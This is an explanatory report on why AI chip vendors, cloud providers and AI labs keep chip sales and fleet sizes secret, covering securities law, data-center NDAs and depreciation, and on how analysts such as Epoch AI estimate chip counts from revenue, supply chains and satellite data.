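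In the model the best companies publish, but Nvidia, whose revenue has doubled in a year, rarely gives a unit count. This may be because investors already know most of the good news. Suppose that, once Nvidia has reported its revenue and margins, the remaining uncertainty about its value covers a range of width w instead of the full range from 0 to 1. The share of companies that stay silent becomes 2c/w. With the same cost, c = 0.2, and a range of w = 0.4, every company stays silent, including the best. Detailed financial reporting can thus make it easier to withhold unit counts, because investors would learn little from a count that would still help buyers.

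The same reasoning would explain why Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 total. Amazon has mostly rented these chips out instead of selling them, so investors had no chip sales figures to go by and learned a lot from a count. Intel's silence about Gaudi 3 sales looks more like that of a company below the threshold.

Evidence on the theory is mixed. Apple's share price fell, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. According to Fortune (2018), the shares were down about 3% in after-hours trading before the news about unit sales and 7.4% afterward. But investors were reacting to several announcements at once, so the difference is only a rough measure of how they judged the silence. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021) found that people with good information disclosed it and people with worse information often kept quiet.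 Many of the people who had to interpret the silence were not suspicious enough of it, so keeping quiet worked better than the theory predicts.

*Redacted Disclosure* (2006), by Verrecchia and Joseph Weber, supports Verrecchia's idea that competition makes disclosure costly. It found that companies in more competitive industries more often removed details from the contracts they filed with the SEC. Shares in companies that removed details became more expensive to trade, a sign that investors worried about the missing information.

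Managers may also use competition as an excuse for secrecy. In *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, Akamah found that companies withheld the names of their largest customers more often when those customers had the power to extract better terms and when the managers were less able. Akamah takes this as evidence that some managers are hiding problems from their own shareholders. When companies withheld the names, investors were slower to work out what a customer's financial trouble meant for the supplier. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on chip counts.

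### The cryptomining cases

Nvidia has been in legal trouble over what it said about who was buying its chips. In 2017 the price of ether, a cryptocurrency, rose from under $10 to nearly $800, and people bought Nvidia's gaming GPUs to "mine" it, or earn coins by verifying transactions. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), Nvidia could not track which GPUs went to miners, but its sales staff, particularly in China, reported that mining was driving demand, and internal estimates also suggested this. In the two quarters at issue, gaming revenue was up 52% and then 25% from a year earlier.

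In its filings for those quarters, Nvidia did not mention mining as a cause of its gaming growth, but it did mention mining for a smaller line of business, sales to computer makers, which included a special product for miners. The SEC found that this combination gave investors the false impression that gaming did not depend much on mining. The SEC (2022) announced that Nvidia would pay $5.5 million, about five hours of its revenue for that fiscal year, without admitting or denying the findings.

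A private lawsuit was potentially much more expensive. Shareholders sued in 2018, alleging that Nvidia and Huang had understated revenue from cryptocurrency miners by more than $1 billion. Without access to Nvidia's full sales records, they relied partly on a consultancy's estimate, which used public data on the computing power of cryptocurrency networks. A trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal but dropped it in December 2024 without ruling on it, so the suit could continue.

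A cautious lawyer could use these cases to argue for saying less. Nvidia's statement about computer makers made its silence on gaming more misleading, and the shareholders built their case on what executives had said. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It held that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission, even of something that Item 303 requires, under the main clause they use to sue over misleading statements. They can still sue over a half-truth. A published chip count could become one if, for example, the vendor knew that many of the chips were sitting in warehouses and didn't mention it.

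But the SEC can still penalize a company for silence where its rules require an explanation, as it did Nvidia in the cryptomining order. Nvidia's April 2026 filing warns that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could delay its customers' deployments. The order suggests that Nvidia would have to tell investors if it had evidence that a significant part of its growth came from customers stockpiling AI chips they could not yet switch on. Nvidia could do so without disclosing how many chips it sold.

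The SEC and the courts have documented the legal risk, but it is an inference that this risk keeps vendors from publishing unit sales. It is probably a secondary reason, because companies publish many other numbers that could mislead by omission, and they manage the risk by adding explanations.

### Protecting customers

Vendors may also withhold unit sales to protect their customers. Nvidia's three largest direct customers in the April quarter spent about $17 billion, $14 billion and $13 billion. A unit count for each would come close to revealing how many chips their data centers were about to receive, or how many servers they were about to build. Nvidia leaves out the customers' names, as accounting rules allow. Nvidia also reports in its filing that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. It does not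 name the company, though OpenAI describes itself in those words.

Nvidia's practice of hiding its customers' names is well documented. The public doesn't know whether its contracts require this, though large buyers would have good reason to insist on it. Confidentiality explains why Nvidia doesn't break its sales down by customer, but not why it withholds the worldwide total for a quarter, since that total would not reveal what any single customer bought.

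Confidentiality better explains why a vendor withholds unit sales when it makes a chip for a single customer, as Broadcom does for Google. If Broadcom published the number of TPUs it had delivered, it would in effect reveal how much Google's fleet had grown. Broadcom may therefore withhold the number more for Google's reasons than for its own.

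## Why do cloud companies and AI labs keep their fleets to themselves?

Cloud companies and AI labs mostly buy or rent chips instead of selling them, so they have less reason than a vendor to hide the average price. But publishing a fleet count would reveal other information, such as how large a model a lab could train next and how badly it needs more chips, power or land. Few companies have explained why they withhold the count, so the best evidence of their motives is what they have said about keeping data-center projects secret.

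### What a fleet reveals

A rival that knew the size of a lab's fleet could estimate how much computing the lab's next model might use:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × length of the training run in seconds

Suppose a lab puts 100,000 H100s on one training run for 100 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. The run would use about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. That is nine times the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s and released in 2024.

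The fleet count would give only an upper limit on the chips used in any one training run, because a lab may split its chips among several runs or use most of them to serve customers. Labs also keep the other numbers in the formula private. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate carbon accounting, asserts that AI providers have business reasons to keep training durations and hardware replacement schedules confidential.

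The size of a lab's fleet also limits how many customers it can serve. A competitor that knew a lab was short of chips could offer discounts to customers who kept hitting usage limits. This is a plausible motive for secrecy, but no lab appears to have stated it.

Secrecy also helps in negotiations. SpaceX's filings imply that Anthropic pays about $46,000 per GPU per year, so SpaceX's other customers can ask for the same rate, and Anthropic's other compute suppliers know what it was willing to pay. A landowner can raise the price after learning that the buyer is a trillion-dollar company planning a large campus. Microsoft has said that it will keep using nondisclosure agreements when it buys land privately, according to GeekWire.

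A lab that rents data-center capacity may not be free to publish its chip counts. Saxena (2026) reports in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that developers prefer not to reveal who might rent a data center, on what terms they are financing it or how they have designed it. A landlord might naturally ask its tenants for similar discretion. But the contracts are mostly private, so the claim that they stop labs from disclosing chip counts is an inference.

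### Secret talks with local governments

A company that wants to build a data center has to tell local officials something about it, and it often has them sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) first. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data-center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. That figure may not be typical of the country, because Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reports that companies used NDAs for four of seven major projects in Wisconsin.

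A data center project in Boyce, Louisiana, shows how long the secrecy can last. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the developer, Applied Digital, and state officials signed some of the nondisclosure agreements in December 2024, under code names such as "Project Lightning". The state announced the project in May 2026, after a local board had approved it. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 170,000 to 210,000 GPUs at the 1.4 to 1.8 kilowatts per GPU implied by figures for CoreWeave and SpaceX. For 17 months, outsiders lacked that power figure, the main number they needed for a rough estimate of the site's chips.

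Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave securities law as the main reason for the NDAs. The company is publicly traded, so news of a possible campus could move its share price. The NDAs are meant to keep officials who don't know the insider trading rules from breaking them by accident. This reason seems genuine, but it no longer applies once the company announces the deal. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that companies share more with officials they trust to keep information private.

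Others in the same story doubted that the agreements were necessary. David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, said that developers control information to gain an advantage. A developer seeking the best terms from several counties does better if no county knows what the last one offered. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, officials refused to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data center. They posted the signed deal, the land appraisals and the water and power agreements online, and construction went ahead. This weakens Bourgeois's claim that without NDAs the work "just doesn't happen", though one project can't prove that every developer would accept such terms.

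Some secrecy continues after a project is public. When a local newspaper asked for Google's water contracts for a site in Botetourt County, Virginia, the water authority blacked out how much water the data center would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

State legislators have tried to limit these agreements, so far with little success. They considered 267 bills on data centers in 2025 and introduced more than 300 in the first six weeks of 2026, according to a background paper from the North Dakota Legislature, but most dealt with other matters, especially energy. By late August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had proposed banning the NDAs. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) found that Delaware's legislature was the only one to have passed a data-center transparency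 measure by then.

In Florida, the state Senate voted for a ban but the House removed it, according to WUSF (2026). The final law, Florida Senate's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), still lets a company keep its plans confidential for 12 months, but data centers can no longer apply for a second year as other businesses can. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned the agreements by executive order in August 2026, but only for agencies under his control, according to Spotlight PA (2026). A bill that would also cover local governments had cleared a state Senate committee by October, according to *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*.

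New Jersey's Senate passed one of the stricter bills on October 29, 2026. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), the bill would make developers attest that they had signed no secrecy agreement, and a town could not approve a project that broke the rule. Even this bill would probably reveal few chip counts, because it would only stop companies from hiding what they have told the authorities, and a town reviewing a site plan has less use for the number of GPUs than for the building's size and its power and water needs.

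### Opposition and security

Companies have reason to expect local opposition when people hear about their data center plans. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of such projects. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures were in Ohio, where four towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A cluster of about 20,000 H100s would exceed that limit.

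Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of US data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to a Data Center Watch report cited by GeekWire. A developer could reasonably decide to say nothing until it has its permits. But secrecy can also create opponents. Microsoft dropped a planned campus in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 after residents objected to the secrecy around it and its possible effect on their electricity bills.

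In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would stop signing NDAs with local governments and end existing ones. *Putting communities first* explains that Microsoft had used them to protect commercial information, deal with early security questions and comply with permitting rules. The company will still try to keep trade secrets out of public records, including the detailed designs and security controls that it may have to submit for building permits. According to GeekWire, it also played a key role in defeating a transparency bill in Washington state. Microsoft has gone further than any other company in opening up its local dealings, but it has not promised to disclose what is inside the buildings. This suggests that fear of the neighbors explains the secrecy about sites much better than the secrecy about fleets. Residents mostly worry about power, water, land and noise, and they would learn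 little more about those from a chip count than from a figure in megawatts.

Physical security is a real concern, but it is a weak reason to withhold a company-wide chip count. In 2021 a Texas man, Seth Pendley, pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, according to the US Justice Department. An attacker needs an address, and perhaps the position of the power lines or the guards, so companies have good reason to withhold floor plans. A worldwide total for Amazon's fleet would not have helped Pendley.

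### Investors and the age of the chips

Investors want fleet data for their own reasons, and the age of the chips matters to them as much as the number. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them, which is called depreciation. If it buys $60 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it assumes four years, the cost is $15 billion a year, and its annual profit before tax is $5 billion lower. If it assumes six years but the chips are worthless after four, it will have to write off the remaining $20 billion at once.

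The largest companies have changed these assumptions several times, as their financial reports show.

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Effective | Expected effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | $3.7 billion more operating income |
| Alphabet (Google) | From 4 to 6 years | January 2023 | $3.4 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon | From 5 to 6 years | January 2024 | $3.1 billion more operating income |
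| Amazon, some servers | From 6 to 5 years | January 2025 | $0.7 billion less operating income |
| Meta, most servers | From 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |

Amazon and Meta moved in opposite directions in the same month. Amazon said AI was speeding up technical change. Their servers differ, so both companies could be right, but outsiders can't check because the categories mix AI chips with ordinary servers.

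The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the big cloud companies were depreciating their chips over too many years, and would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so an old chip can become uneconomic to run long before it breaks. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that demand for old chips was strong, and that CoreWeave had rented out a batch of returned H100s at 95% of the original price. Intrator has an interest in old chips holding their value, and those H100s were only about three years old, whereas the dispute is about years five and six.

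A table of chips by model and year of purchase would let investors apply their own assumptions about how long chips last. Instead, investors get total capital expenditure, which includes buildings that last for decades. Meta's was $72 billion in 2025. Epoch AI points out that hyperscalers do not report how much of this spending goes to AI chips. Oracle has given a little more detail, saying that the "vast majority" of its spending goes to computing equipment because it leases its data centers. A company that assumes its chips will last a long time might prefer not to publish their ages, but no document shows that any company withholds this information for that reason.

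Environmental researchers have the same problem. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, modeled the footprint of AI video generation and had to assume how long a GPU lasts. Of the inputs they varied, that assumption had the largest effect on their estimate of how much the hardware depletes mineral resources.

### How training compute disappeared from the papers

AI labs used to publish their models' training compute. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) reported about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and Google's paper on PaLM (2022) reported about 2.5 × 10^24 operations on 6,144 TPU chips. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the hardware and the training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Google's report on PaLM 2 left out similar details two months later.

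OpenAI's statement gives the clearest documented motive in this area, though it combines two reasons that outsiders can't separate. Rivals could use the figure to judge what matching GPT-4 would take, which is a commercial worry. It could also be a safety worry if more companies then raced to build such models.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, tracks what AI developers disclose. In the first edition, in October 2023, the ten companies earned on average only 17% of the available points on compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score across all subjects had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may come from the new questions and companies added in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least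 about. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer most of the questions and stay in business, though IBM isn't competing to build the largest model.

Developers that let anyone download their models have tended to publish more. Meta gave a figure for Llama 3.1, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using about 2.8 million GPU-hours. But a training run may use only a small part of a lab's fleet. SemiAnalysis estimated a month later that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, 24 times as many as it reported using for V3. Even if every lab went back to publishing training compute, outsiders would learn the minimum number of chips each lab must have had but little about the total.

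### When companies boast

AI labs also have some strong reasons to talk about their fleets. A lab that is raising money wants investors to believe that it can keep up. Researchers it wants to hire care about how many chips they will get to use. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people Meta was recruiting asked for the fewest people to manage and the most GPUs. A lab might also hope that a rival will give up if the lead looks too large, though this is a guess based on economic theory about companies that build capacity to keep others out.

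xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been both secretive and boastful about the same site. It had officials in Memphis sign NDAs over its Colossus data center, and residents learned of the project only weeks before it began operating, according to the campaigner Noël, in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*. Once Colossus was running, xAI advertised that it had installed 100,000 GPUs in 122 days and then doubled the number. The count was worth hiding while local opponents could still stop the project and worth publishing when it could attract investors and engineers.

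Companies' boasts about their fleets are often hard to check because they describe plans. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy about 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year and bring its total to the equivalent of 600,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had done so. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, a third fewer than planned, so either Meta fell short or Omdia's estimate was much too low.

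Since 2025, companies have often used gigawatts in their largest announcements. That autumn, OpenAI announced deals for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed with Broadcom. "Five million GPUs" would impress investors too, so the wish to impress doesn't explain the choice of unit.

Timing is probably a bigger reason. Companies secure buildings before they choose chips, as Anthropic's leases show, so in 2025 OpenAI could give a gigawatt figure for the end of the decade but could only have guessed at a chip count. A gigawatt figure also reveals little new, since utilities and state governments often publish a site's power capacity anyway, as Louisiana did for Boyce. And it leaves out what suppliers and rivals most want to know, such as how many chips of each kind the company is buying and at what price. No company has explained its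 choice of unit in these terms, so all three explanations are inferences.

These reasons also explain why companies disclose some chip counts. CoreWeave was about to sell shares when it disclosed that it had at least 250,000 GPUs. They were already running, so it did not have to guess the number. It gave only a minimum and did not say which GPU models it had, so investors could see that it was large, but Nvidia's other customers learned little about what it had paid.

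## How do outsiders estimate the number of chips, and how wrong have they been?

Most outsiders estimate chip shipments by dividing a vendor's chip revenue by the price of one chip. They know Nvidia's total best, because Nvidia reports so much about its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, within 3% of the 7 million Jensen Huang stated. However, Epoch already knew Huang's figures when it published. Estimates for other vendors are much less reliable. When Epoch estimated Amazon's Trainium2 chips without a company total, its number was too high by a factor of 1.8. Outsiders know even less about who owns the chips, how many are running and where they are.

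### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of GPUs

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's compute revenue and removes 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It then uses Nvidia's comments on its results to divide the rest among chip models, and divides each model's revenue by a price taken from press reports and analysts:

number of GPUs of one model = hardware revenue × that model's share ÷ average price

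The quarter to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia gave more detail than usual. Sales of the China-market H20 were $4.6 billion, about 13% of compute revenue, so the total was about $35 billion. Blackwell made up nearly 70%, which leaves about 17% for the H100 and H200. With Epoch's price ranges, and ignoring the small deduction for software, the calculation looks like this:

| Model | Revenue | Price per GPU | Number of GPUs |
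|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $24.5 billion | $33,000 to $42,000 | 580,000 to 740,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000 to $13,000 | 350,000 to 460,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $6.0 billion | $22,000 to $30,000 | 200,000 to 270,000 |

Assuming mid-range prices, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million GPUs that quarter. The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but accounted for almost a third of the GPUs, because it was cheap. An analyst who divided the whole $35 billion by the price of a Blackwell GPU would have missed more than a quarter of the chips.

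The price of a GPU is also hard to estimate, because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs alone. Most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so the effect on Nvidia's average price per GPU is probably much smaller. Epoch AI uses wide price ranges instead of modeling this effect separately.

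Epoch AI combines the uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch publishes the middle 90% of the results as its range. It says the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. The database behind Epoch's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s for the first quarter of 2022 (excluding most of January), with a range of 113,423 to 191,482. Epoch leaves the figures unrounded so that they add up more accurately, but only the first one or two digits are meaningful.

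### Checking against Huang's totals

Huang's totals for sales outside China are the best available check on the method.

| | Epoch's estimate | Huang's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell GPUs (packages) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | About 10.7 million | About 11.5 million | 7% too low |

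The estimate of the total is closer than the estimate for either generation because the errors partly cancel out. They cancel less in H100-equivalents, since each missing Blackwell GPU counts for about two and a half H100s.

The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended, and so count too few GPUs. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper estimate above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. This was a reasonable use of new evidence, but it means that the estimate partly depends on Huang's number, so the match does not independently confirm it.

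Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper GPUs outside China, but Huang said $100 billion. At Huang's average price of $25,000, $126 billion would have bought about 5 million GPUs, too many to round down to 4 million. Epoch suggests several explanations, including rounding, server parts and sales of the L40, a cheaper GPU that is not in its model.

Some of the revenue Epoch assigned to Hopper may also have come from Blackwell. At mid-range prices, Epoch's 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs account for roughly $100 billion. Dividing that by Huang's 3 million gives about $33,000 each, the bottom of Epoch's price range for the cheaper of the two main Blackwell models. But if about $18 billion of the Hopper revenue belonged to Blackwell, both generations would come close to Huang's totals at ordinary prices. Epoch considers this possible but notes that Nvidia's comments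 on the split between the two generations were fairly specific.

Installation rates also suggest that the Blackwell estimate is too low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of its 72-GPU racks a week, or about 72,000 GPUs. Based on Epoch's prices, Nvidia had sold roughly 950,000 Blackwell GPUs by then. If the total reached only 2.54 million by late October, Nvidia shipped about 61,000 a week to all its customers, fewer than the hyperscalers alone were installing in April. Huang's figure of 3 million would require about 79,000 a week, which seems more likely for a product whose sales were growing.

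The method has become harder to use since then. Nvidia's new revenue categories no longer separate compute from networking, and prices for its newest GPUs, the Rubin generation, aren't yet well documented. An outsider estimating chip numbers for the October 2026 quarter would have to guess compute's share of revenue, the split between Blackwell and Rubin, and Rubin's price.

### Google's TPUs, by way of Broadcom

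Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Epoch attributes about $12 billion to Google.

Google's share is itself an estimate. For 2024, Epoch could subtract the about $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending with Broadcom. Meta had to disclose this only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch used the growth in Google's capital spending and analysts' estimates to put Google's share at $11 billion to $13 billion.

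Prices are harder, because Google and Broadcom don't publish them. Epoch adds up the cost of a TPU's die, memory, packaging and other parts, and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch puts Broadcom's recent margins between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and about $14,300 at the higher one. If Google had bought only such chips in 2025, its $12 billion would have paid for 1.2 million at the lower price or 840,000 at the higher one.

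The mix of chips matters even more. Epoch's median prices are $4,100 for the v6e (mainly for inference), $6,000 for the v5p (mainly for training) and $12,000 for the newer, more powerful v7. If Google had spent all $12 billion on one model, it would have received 2.9 million v6e chips, 2 million v5p chips or 1 million v7 chips. It actually bought all three. If it spent half the money on the v6e and a quarter on each of the others, it would have received about 2.2 million chips. If it spent half on the v7 and a quarter on each of the others, the total would be about 1.7 million.

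Epoch AI's information on the mix of TPU generations comes largely from conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch concluded that Google switches to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed. Its revised estimate had only 5% more chips but 36% more computing power.

Some outside evidence supports the prices. One research firm gave $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to Epoch AI's medians. But it put the v7 at $8,000, a third below Epoch's figure, while two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. There is no company total for TPUs to check the result against, so an error as large as the one for Trainium2 could go unnoticed.

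Estimating chip numbers from Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder, because outsiders now have to divide a much larger sum among more customers. Tan now says that shipments of TPUs to Google, TPUs to Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are all increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its fourth fiscal quarter, more than in all of 2025.

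Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power. Google no longer owns all the TPUs that Broadcom ships.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Another way to check the estimates is to ask whether suppliers could have made enough parts for that many chips. Epoch AI estimates the supply of three inputs: wafers for the most advanced dies, TSMC's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory. It then calculates how much of each the chips in its sales database would have needed, allowing for defective parts and for chips that vendors had built but not yet sold.

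Supply figures are estimates too. For example, TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000, and Epoch's figures for the other three quarters of the year were 6% to 13% above SemiAnalysis's. For packaging, Epoch takes outside estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

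Epoch estimates that in 2025 the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity and 10% of the advanced wafers. The memory and packaging figures limit how far the true number of chips could exceed Epoch's count. If the supply estimates and the mix of chips are right, the four companies could have built at most about 11% more chips before running out of memory, and 15% more before running out of packaging. The wafer figure hardly limits the count. Phones and other products use most of the wafers, so the true number of AI chips could be several times Epoch's count without exceeding the total supply.

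The memory ceiling is high enough to include the Blackwell GPUs that Epoch may have missed. Memory costs roughly $15 per gigabyte, and the two main Blackwell models have 192 and 288 gigabytes, so an extra 460,000 Blackwell GPUs would have needed $1.3 billion to $2 billion of memory. The unexplained 10% of the memory market is worth about $3.5 billion, so the memory data are consistent with both Huang's total and Epoch's.

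This check can only rule out impossible estimates, so an estimate that passes may still be wrong. It starts from the chip counts in Epoch AI's sales database, and Epoch warns that any error in those counts carries through to the result. Epoch also trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones, partly because it has to guess when parts went into chips that were sold months later. It estimates that the four companies used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second. Some of that drop was real, because TSMC was adding capacity quickly, but some could come from wrong guesses about timing.

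A more independent test supports Epoch AI's cost estimates. When US export controls stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch divided that by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported.

The H20s also show how a count from parts and a count from sales can differ even when both are right. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. A count from parts would include them because they had used memory and packaging capacity, but a count based on revenue would leave them out.

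### Data centers from above, and the Trainium2 miss

From satellite images of a data center's buildings and cooling equipment, analysts can estimate how much power the site can use and how many chips it could hold. The images don't show which chips are inside, so analysts also need company statements, permits or press reports.

This method used to cover only a small part of the world's chips, and it still covers less than half. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset captured 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. The 44% depends on Epoch's estimate of the world total, so the site data can't easily be used to check that total.

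Amazon's Trainium2 chips were the best test of working from data centers to a company's total, because Epoch published its estimate in January 2026, before Amazon gave a number. Epoch AI tracked two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It later described the calculation, which has three steps:

- The Indiana site had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and the Mississippi site about 320,000, for a total of about 1.03 million.
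- The two sites held 70% to 85% of all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used.
- Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips.

The total is about 2.5 million with the lowest shares (1.03 million ÷ 0.70 ÷ 0.60) and about 1.35 million with the highest. Epoch AI's simulation of these inputs gave a median of 1.9 million and a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, but Epoch first published an estimate of 2.5 million. In February Amazon announced 1.4 million chips, and the next month Epoch cut its estimate to match.

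Amazon's figure is barely inside the range. Either almost all Trainium2 chips went to Anthropic's big sites or Epoch overestimated how many chips those sites held. Epoch puts its uncertainty about a typical site at a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so both are possible. Either way, guesses about the rest of Amazon's fleet caused much of the error, and outsiders would still have to make those guesses even if they could count the chips at the two sites.

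A forecast based on manufacturing was more accurate. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million. The forecast's accuracy may be partly luck, since Morgan Stanley made it early and counted chips in production, not deliveries. But packaging orders cover all of Amazon's chips, while a satellite image covers only one site.

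Analysts can also start from power figures that a company discloses itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published such figures over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, with some delay for installation. This gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.2 million. If OpenAI got the newest GPUs sooner than other customers did, the true figure would be higher, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

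### Huawei, AMD and the commercial analysts

Epoch AI's outside sources on Huawei disagree about the mix of chips as well as the total. These are the figures for 2025:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C (newer) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | About 200,000 | About 600,000 | About 800,000 |

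Epoch relies mostly on SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed. Leaving aside the Commerce Department's figure, which may not cover all of Huawei's chips, the other two outside estimates differ more in computing power than in chip count. Epoch converts its estimate of 800,000 chips into about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's 700,000 chips would equal only about 390,000 H100-equivalents, because fewer of them are the faster 910C. Bernstein's estimate is 13% lower than Epoch's in chips but 26% lower in computing power. That puts it below Epoch's range, which therefore looks too narrow.

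AMD's AI GPU revenue and prices are both uncertain. Epoch estimates that AMD earned $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion from AI GPUs in the second quarter of 2025. Its MI300X cost $10,000 to $15,000, and the newer MI325X cost $10,000 to $20,000. If AMD had sold only these two models, it could have sold anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 GPUs. This threefold range matters less than it would for Nvidia, because AMD sells far fewer chips.

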